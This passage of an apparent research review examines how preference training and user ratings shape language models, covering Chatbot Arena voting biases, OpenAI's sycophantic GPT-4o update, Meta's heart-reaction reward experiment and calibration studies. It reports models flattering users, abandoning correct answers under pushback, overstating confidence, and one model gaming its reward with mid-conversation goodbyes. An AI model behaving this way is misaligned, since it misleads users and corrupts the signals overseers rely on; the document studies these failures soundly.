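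Votes against refusals also affect the public ranking. With the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers who want a high rank therefore have a reason to make their models refuse less, even if they don't train on the votes.

### Confidence, formatting and agreement

Refusals come up in only a small share of Arena's pairs. For a broader picture, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They then compared those judgements with the votes. Their measure, called strength, is

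$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here κ measures agreement between the trait and the votes beyond chance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the comparison produces a clear choice.

| Traits that votes favoured | Strength | Traits that votes disfavoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
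| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Voters may strongly dislike refusals even though the figure for them is small. If one answer refused in 10% of pairs, a strength of −0.05 would mean a κ of −0.5, and the refusal would win only a quarter of those pairs. The table also shows that voters reward accuracy, at least as Gemini judges it. But they reward confidence about as much and penalise admissions of uncertainty, which encourages models to sound more certain than they should.

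Most of these preferences also appear outside Arena. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics, people also favoured long, confident and factually correct answers, though they wanted more politeness and less casual language. In MultiPref, where several annotators judged the same pairs, the strength of the preference for verbosity was about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing ordinary users with experts would therefore weaken the preference for length but not remove it, and replacing them with GPT-4 Turbo would not weaken it.

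In April 2025, Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released. Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts and found that the Arena version was almost always more verbose, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted. Their comparison doesn't show how Meta trained the Arena version, but length and formatting are the traits that Arena's voters favour most.

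Arena voters also lean slightly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 12,759 Arena comparisons and found that the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% and less agreeable in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. This gap of 8.6 points is a little smaller than the one in HH, but it comes from more worrying cases. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for claims of little consequence to 16.3 for serious ones, while the gap in HH shrank.

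Someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend may vote for the answer that takes their side, whereas a crowdworker playing a user has less personal stake in the answer. But the datasets also differ in other ways.

### How often refusals bother users in ordinary conversations

Refusals seem to play little part in everyday dissatisfaction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied what people type after an answer, such as "Great job!" or a rephrased request, in two large collections of logged conversations. From each collection, they sampled 1,000 turns that received positive feedback, 1,000 that received negative feedback and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations come from Chatbot Arena, and less than 1% in WildChat, which records people using GPT models for daily tasks. The refusal rate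 did not differ meaningfully between answers that received negative feedback and those that received positive feedback.

The result is weaker because the language model used to identify feedback found only 36% of the turns containing it in conversations that the researchers had labelled completely by hand. That many misses could hide a real link between refusals and complaints. Users who meet a refusal may also leave without typing anything, whereas an Arena voter sees the refusal beside a compliant answer.

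The same logs contain some evidence for the Arena pattern. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Some praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M was part of an attempt to talk the model into harmful tasks. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward the model for complying with such requests.

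The two sets of findings are compatible, because refusals can be a rare cause of complaint and still lose most of the votes in which they appear. A small share of pairs can also have a large effect on training, as the editing experiments on OLMo 2 showed.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company realised that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

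OpenAI published two explanations the following week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

For such updates, OpenAI trains the model with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first account describes such ratings as an established part of OpenAI's training, so probably only the extra signal was new.

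Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

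OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its safety checks focused on harm that a malicious user might try to cause. The update's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

A/B tests have a weakness here because the people being flattered supply the scores. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two later user studies in which approval and accuracy diverged. About 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to be agreeable to different degrees. When simulated users repeatedly challenged the model's answers to TruthfulQA questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the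 ordinary model 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary model.

The agreeable versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary model. The ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks, and the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower because of its manner. Still, a company that chose between these models on satisfaction alone would have no reason to pick the most accurate one and would not notice anything wrong with the least accurate.

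### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI could directly observe what went into the update, how it had performed in testing and what the testers reported, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In its second account, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably amplified the shift.

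This is plausible. If thumbs-up ratings favour agreement, adding them to the reward can make a model more sycophantic, as the covariance result predicts, and Arena's votes show that users favour agreement in some circumstances. But neither account reports an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, such as training the same update with and without it and comparing the two models on a sycophancy test. The accounts also do not give the weight of the new signal or the model's sycophancy scores before and after the update.

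The role of memory is also uncertain, because OpenAI had seen cases in which a model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. The case supports the conclusion that a model trained partly on user ratings became markedly more sycophantic and that OpenAI's main tests missed it, but it does not show that the ratings alone were responsible.

OpenAI promised changes to both training and testing. It said it would:

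- give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback, and adjust training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release;
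- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The launch rules address the failure most directly, since they let a tester's judgement override a favourable user score. Measuring long-term satisfaction is a weaker safeguard. It might detect flattery that users tire of, but someone can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that keeps endorsing a mistaken belief. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

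### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test of the same idea. Meta's researchers trained a version of Llama 3 70B partly on the heart emojis that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one.

Hearts, like thumbs, rate a single answer, so they do not form preference pairs. Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier on a million conversations to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. To check that this works, they kept one answer from each pair in the helpfulness half of HH and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the original pairs.

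Han and colleagues read the data and found that users tended to give hearts to warm, encouraging messages, to goodbyes and to factual answers they perceived as correct. The classifier struggled to tell factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped, so the researchers left the bias in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

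They trained three models with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), changing only the weight on predicted hearts (the love reward). Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the safety reward applied to adversarial requests and the love reward to prompts from Meta AI's users. Each model then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
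|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. It was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers became more cheerful without getting longer.

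The clearest side effect was that the aggressive model learned to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes turn after turn. Nobody at Meta had asked for shorter conversations, but goodbyes correlated with the reward. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often react as they leave. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

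Safety changed much less. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight on hearts and no further at the higher one. The safety reward may have limited the damage, but the researchers did not train a model without it to measure its effect.

The comparison with GPT-4o is also incomplete because Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. A model could have become more willing to endorse users' mistakes without changing any figure in the table except, perhaps, the number of hearts. Meta and OpenAI both used predicted or measured user approval to help decide whether to release a model. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts from live users, and Han and colleagues recommend using the classifier to screen new models. They add that it should be used alongside separate checks for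 helpfulness, factuality and safety, because by itself it mainly captures a positive tone.

Han and colleagues suggest stopping the goodbyes by rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This would probably work for farewells that interrupt a conversation, because they are plainly unhelpful. It would be less effective against flattery, which helpfulness reward models can also score highly.

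## Sycophancy learned from neutral-looking data in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO, even though its preference pairs, unlike the user votes in Chatbot Arena, do not favour answers that agree with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) traces most of the change to the models that wrote the answers. The pairs come from Dolci, so they are general-purpose rather than helpfulness-only data.

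### Pushing back on correct answers

The test has two turns. A model first correctly answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. The user then objects without naming another option. The researchers used 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "An expert in this field says that answer is definitely wrong." A switch to a wrong answer counts as sycophantic. A model's flip rate is the share of correct answers it switches to wrong ones, averaged over all 11 objections.

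To compare models fairly, the researchers kept only questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. Of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 1,032 qualified, and the researchers used 1,000 of them. These questions are fairly easy, since even a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered them all correctly, and many are about psychology, marketing or nutrition.

OLMo 3 7B switched 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage barely changed the rate, which ended at 33.0%. DPO raised the rate for 10 of the 11 objections, and the other never caused a switch after either SFT or DPO. After DPO, the rates for individual objections ranged from 0% to 92%, so the average depends heavily on the choice of objections.

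### Delta learning

DPO on Dolci uses about 125,000 pairs made by delta learning, 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 longer conversations. In the delta-learning pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so the label records only which model wrote the answer.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) had shown that such pairs can improve a model even when both answers are worse than the model's own. In its simplest experiment, "better" meant having more bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming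 a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1.

DPO had pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the answers, far beyond the examples themselves. This is useful when the difference is quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on answers from models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the official Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks without needing GPT-4o's judgements, which had cost roughly $10,000. But two models differ in more than quality, and DPO can amplify those other differences too.

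### What the student learns from its teachers

Call the model that writes the chosen answers $C$ and the one that writes the rejected answers $R$. Given two answers, one from each, the probability that $y_1$ came from $C$ is

$$\sigma\left(\log \frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log \frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything $C$ writes more often than $R$, even if $C$ rarely writes it. Blank and colleagues approximate this reward for sycophancy as $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two teachers' flip rates.

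Qwen3-32B flips 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B flips 0.6%, a ratio of about 23. Suppose a student starts with a flip rate of 12.5% and trains on this reward with a tilt strength of 0.5. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then gives a flip rate of 42%, well above either teacher's. This assumes training on conversations with objections, and Dolci has hardly any of these, so the calculation illustrates how a student can overshoot its teachers but does not predict the size of the effect.

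To test this, the researchers had nine models from three families write new answers to the delta-learning prompts. They then trained OLMo 3's SFT model on answers from 15 new pairs of teachers. Across the pairs, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' flip rates (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of the pairs, with each teacher's own flip rate in brackets.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Student's flip rate |
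|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

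The first two rows show the reversal test, in which swapping the labels on the same answers took the student from well above the SFT model's 12.5% to almost zero. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the original labels, and its appendix gives 38.1%.) The swap also lowered the student's MMLU accuracy from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because the student had picked up the small model's wordiness and ran out of space before answering.

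In most of these families the larger model is also the more sycophantic one, so the student could be learning something else that comes with size. The OLMo 2 pair helps separate the two explanations because its smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student flipped more when that model wrote the chosen answers. But the last two rows fit the size explanation better. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet using its answers as the chosen ones roughly doubled the student's flip rate.

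The strong correlation also depends on one teacher, Qwen3-0.6B. The six pairs that include it (counting the original pair) have by far the most extreme ratios, and the published rates for the other ten give an R² of only about 0.2. The reversal test is solid evidence that the choice of teachers matters. The evidence that the teachers' relative sycophancy predicts the student's is weaker, at least for fairly similar teachers.

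### An audit of the pairs

Only 4% of Dolci's pairs are longer conversations, so few could show a model giving in to an objection. Blank and colleagues searched these for users correcting the model and found 11 cases about facts. The user typically asked the model to add something it had missed, and both answers in the pair did so.

They also checked whether Dolci has the more general bias described by Shapira and colleagues, in which the data reward agreement with whatever the user believes. Claude Sonnet 5 scored how strongly each answer in every pair endorsed the user's view, without knowing which answer was the chosen one. By this measure, chosen answers were no more agreeable than rejected ones, and the data favored correcting users who were wrong. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true premises.

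That is consistent with the covariance result, which concerns the reward for answers to a given prompt. Dolci's labels favour correction on the prompts in the dataset, but the reward implied by those labels could still favour giving in on prompts the dataset lacks, such as an objection to a correct answer.

Another group reached a similar conclusion about the data in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). A language model labelled fewer than 1% of the DPO examples as sycophantic, and the sycophantic answers were rejected more often than chosen. The paper describes the change in OLMo 3 as subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no visible sign of it.

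However, the data may not be perfectly neutral. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures training data along a direction in a model's activations associated with sycophancy. A sample of OLMo 3's preference data averaged +0.066 on this scale, while Tülu 3's averaged +0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. A judge might not notice such a slight bias in any single pair, but it could still add up over 100,000 pairs.

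### Why filtering did not help

The probe method that found the pairs behind OLMo 2's lost refusals failed here. Removing up to 60,000 of its highest-ranked pairs from Dolci did not reduce sycophancy.

By itself, this could mean the probe picked the wrong pairs, so Blank and colleagues also tried to make sycophancy worse. They wrote a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, then scored each delta-learning pair by how much more the prompt raised the probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs, and there was no difference with OLMo 3's usual settings. The same method did find unusually sycophantic pairs in an older dataset made without delta learning.

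The amount of data mattered more than which pairs were selected. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta-learning pairs gave flip rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 31.1%. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO model, so a developer could delete a large part of Dolci and see little improvement.

The training method also affected the flip rate. The researchers tried six other contrastive objectives, which, like DPO, learn from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. All six produced flip rates between 32 and 45%. The highest, 44.5%, is unreliable because that model gave no readable answer in almost half of its second turns. SFT on Dolci's chosen answers alone gave a rate of 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as DPO's. Imitating the chosen answers therefore accounted for some of the effect, but most of it also required the rejected answers.

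### Tülu 3, where DPO lowered sycophancy

Preference learning can reduce sycophancy. Tülu 3 8B's official DPO stage, which used pairs that GPT-4o had selected from the answers of many models, lowered the flip rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues' description of sycophancy as "a feature of the method itself", meaning preference learning, is therefore too strong.

The researchers then kept Tülu 3's SFT model and its DPO prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the answers. The flip rate rose to 27.0%, close to the 28.6% from training the same SFT model on Dolci. Changing only the answers turned a small fall into a large rise, so OLMo 3's starting model cannot be the main cause.

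Using many teachers probably weakens the influence of any one teacher's habits. In OLMo 3, training on only the GPT-judged half of Dolci gave a flip rate of 21.1%, between the SFT model's rate and the delta-learning students' rates. Delta learning does not always raise sycophancy. The student trained to prefer OLMo 2 32B's answers to OLMo 2 7B's ended slightly less sycophantic than it started.

### The Llama model whose overall sycophancy hardly changed

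The result from Bhalla and colleagues is harder to reconcile. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with SFT and then DPO. Its overall sycophancy was already high after SFT and changed only slightly during DPO. Goodfire had expected a general increase but found an increase only on pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, where the SFT model answered neutrally and the DPO model praised the user.

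Some of the physics pairs in Dolci reward this. In one, a user complains that nobody will properly explain what a photon is. The chosen answer begins "You're absolutely right to be frustrated" and calls the concern profoundly valid, while the rejected answer simply gives a definition. An audit that counts endorsements of factual claims could easily label this pair neutral, since sympathy and praise aren't agreement with a false belief.

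The data mix cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups trained on Dolci. The starting model is a weak explanation. Tülu 3 8B is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its flip rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues trained it on Dolci, although it had gone through a different SFT stage. Training strength might matter. In related experiments on the same Llama model, Bhalla and colleagues used a tenth of OLMo 3's learning rate. If they did so here too, DPO may have changed the model less.

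The choice of test is the most likely explanation. Bhalla and colleagues averaged scores across 15 tasks, including political and philosophical opinions, feedback on writing, and advice about personal conflicts. Only one task, "are-you-sure", resembles the objections in the OLMo 3 test. If its score rose by 19 points and the other 14 stayed the same, the average would rise by 1.3 points. Giving in to objections can also be quite separate from flattery. When Blank and colleagues were choosing their system prompt, an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the flip rate by 16 points, but an instruction to be extremely sycophantic and always agree raised it by only 0.8 points.

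Even a small change to the objection can remove the effect. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" On these, OLMo 3 switched 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so there was almost no room for an increase. Tülu 3 started lower, and its rate fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after the same delta-learning run that had more than doubled its flip rate on the original objections. The wording therefore reversed the comparison for Tülu 3, although the researchers say it doesn't affect their conclusions because they compare models with one another.

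The test also leaves out conversations in which the model is wrong and the user rightly objects. A model that had become more willing to revise its answers in general would flip more often on this test, but it would also correct more of its own mistakes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses some prompts that name the correct option and others that name a wrong one, which could help distinguish sycophancy from a general willingness to revise, but its models include OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 rather than OLMo 3. Running both groups' tests on the same checkpoints would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

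Blank and colleagues recommend that developers use teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or have a judge select answers from a large pool of models. Whether two teachers appear similar depends heavily on how sycophancy is measured. Qwen3-32B flips its answer more than 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B when the user merely objects. When the user names a wrong option, Qwen3-32B flips 54% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 59%, so a developer using that test would have judged the pair well matched.

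## Calibration, and answers that convince raters without being correct

A model can mislead a user who has expressed no opinion, either by sounding more certain than it should or by making the errors in a wrong answer hard to find. Preference training can encourage both, because raters judge how an answer looks and often can't check whether it is correct.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

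As a formula, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Here $b$ runs over the confidence groups, usually ten. For each group, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of correct answers, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence, and $n_b$ is the number of answers. $N$ is the total number of answers across all groups. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, and if the model gave no other answers, its ECE is 0.20. If it also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that group has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.10.

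A model can have a low ECE and still know little. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to every option on four-option questions. It is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. Some studies therefore also report AUC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. At an AUC of 0.5, the model's confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

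The result also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D, or they can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. The two can disagree. For example, a model might give the token "B" a probability of 55% and then write that it is 90% sure. A reward model's input includes the written claim but not the probability, so preference training can affect stated confidence directly but token probabilities only indirectly.

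### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In the best-known example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training (all training after pretraining) made them less well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves.

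Comparing only those two points cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF, or the effects of helpfulness data from those of safety data. It also cannot separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the switch to a chat format, which may matter by itself. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* summarizes research showing that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

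Calibration also varies widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

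Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of two-option questions, but only 60% of them are correct. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673 without any new knowledge. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should leave few such easy improvements to make, provided the model can tell how likely it is to reach each answer before it starts writing. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but support the rest of the argument with weaker theorems and experiments.

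In the experiments, each model answered the same question many times, and another language model reduced every reply to a short answer. The model's confidence was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. Chat models were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering. Poor calibration in a chat model therefore doesn't prove that its preference data was at fault.

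Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of preference training by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. By contrast, most of the TruthfulQA losses in the small Pythia and Llama models came from SFT. However, the Mistral comparison covers only one model family.

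Preference training doesn't correct miscalibrated confidence the way pretraining does. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the model favours the chosen answer more heavily, regardless of how often such answers are true. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this pushes models towards overconfidence.

The formula for the best solution in RLHF shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, on a set of two-option questions, the starting model gives its favoured answer 60% of the time and that answer is right on 60% of the questions, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the reward model scores the favoured answer higher by 1, whether or not it is right. With β at 0.5, the favoured answer's share rises to 92%. It is still right on only 60% of the questions, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.32. If the reward model scored correct answers higher instead, accuracy would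 rise along with confidence and the gap would be smaller.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct explanation for stated confidence. They first asked four public models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two had been trained with PPO or DPO, and the other two were the same models before that training. The earlier versions used a range of scores, while the PPO and DPO versions mostly gave scores near the top.

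The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. When the two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score. This held for good answers, where high confidence may be appropriate, and for answers that raters had rejected. Adding a high score to the rejected answer and a low score to the chosen one made the reward models pick the rejected answer much more often.

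A number added to an answer is an artificial cue that rarely appears in ordinary preference data. But the direction of the effect is consistent with Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured confident statements and penalized admissions of uncertainty.

Leng and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one version, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's bias could affect the scores directly. They also tested two fixes, PPO-M and PPO-C. The table gives the ECE of Llama's stated confidence when it had to answer without showing its reasoning.

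| Test | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
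| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The maths result is extreme because the SFT model got only 12% of those questions right when it answered without showing its working, while its average stated confidence must have been about 98%.

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE on four of these six tests, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration. It raised Mistral's ECE on five of the six, by less than 0.02 each time. Part of Llama's improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from 71.8% to 76.4% on CommonsenseQA. Higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model's confidence stays the same.

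The version with confidence requests is better evidence for the proposed mechanism. Llama's ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO on five of the six tests, and its AUC on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.58 to 0.51. When the reward model rated answers that included confidence scores, training raised those scores for both right and wrong answers.

### Two repairs to the reward

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each preference pair by attaching a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to both the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. They then trained the reward model further with the loss

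$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\big)$$

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen answers, and the second does the reverse for rejected answers.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and calculates

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

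Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0.5 and an answer scores 1.0. The final reward is 1.4 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.6 if it stated 10%. If the answer scores 0 instead, the final reward is −0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.4 at 10%, so the model earns more by stating low confidence.

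Both repairs gave Llama a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on every test in the table, and general chat ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, ordinary PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. But the repaired models' AUC was only 0.49 to 0.61 across the six tests. Their confidence was closer to their average accuracy but still did little to help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

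Neither repair uses the correct answers to any questions, which saves the work of collecting them but ties confidence to the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores a polished mistake too highly, both methods encourage the language model to state that mistake confidently. PPO-C has another weakness. It compares each score with a running average across prompts, but preference pairs only determine how answers to the same prompt compare, so a score above the average might reflect an easy or pleasant prompt rather than a good answer.

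The same idea works with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the DPO loss and continued training an existing DPO version of Mistral 7B with the combined loss. Its ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered it to 0.212, so the data accounted for part of the gain. On SciQ, ordinary DPO reduced the ECE from 0.085 to 0.015, while the modified loss raised it to 0.097.

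### Restoring calibration afterwards

Xiao and colleagues work with token probabilities and repair the finished chat model. They attribute the problem to preference collapse. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, a model that matched the raters would give it 60% of the two answers' combined probability. A preference-trained model usually gives it much more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this concentration carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on a single letter, right or wrong.

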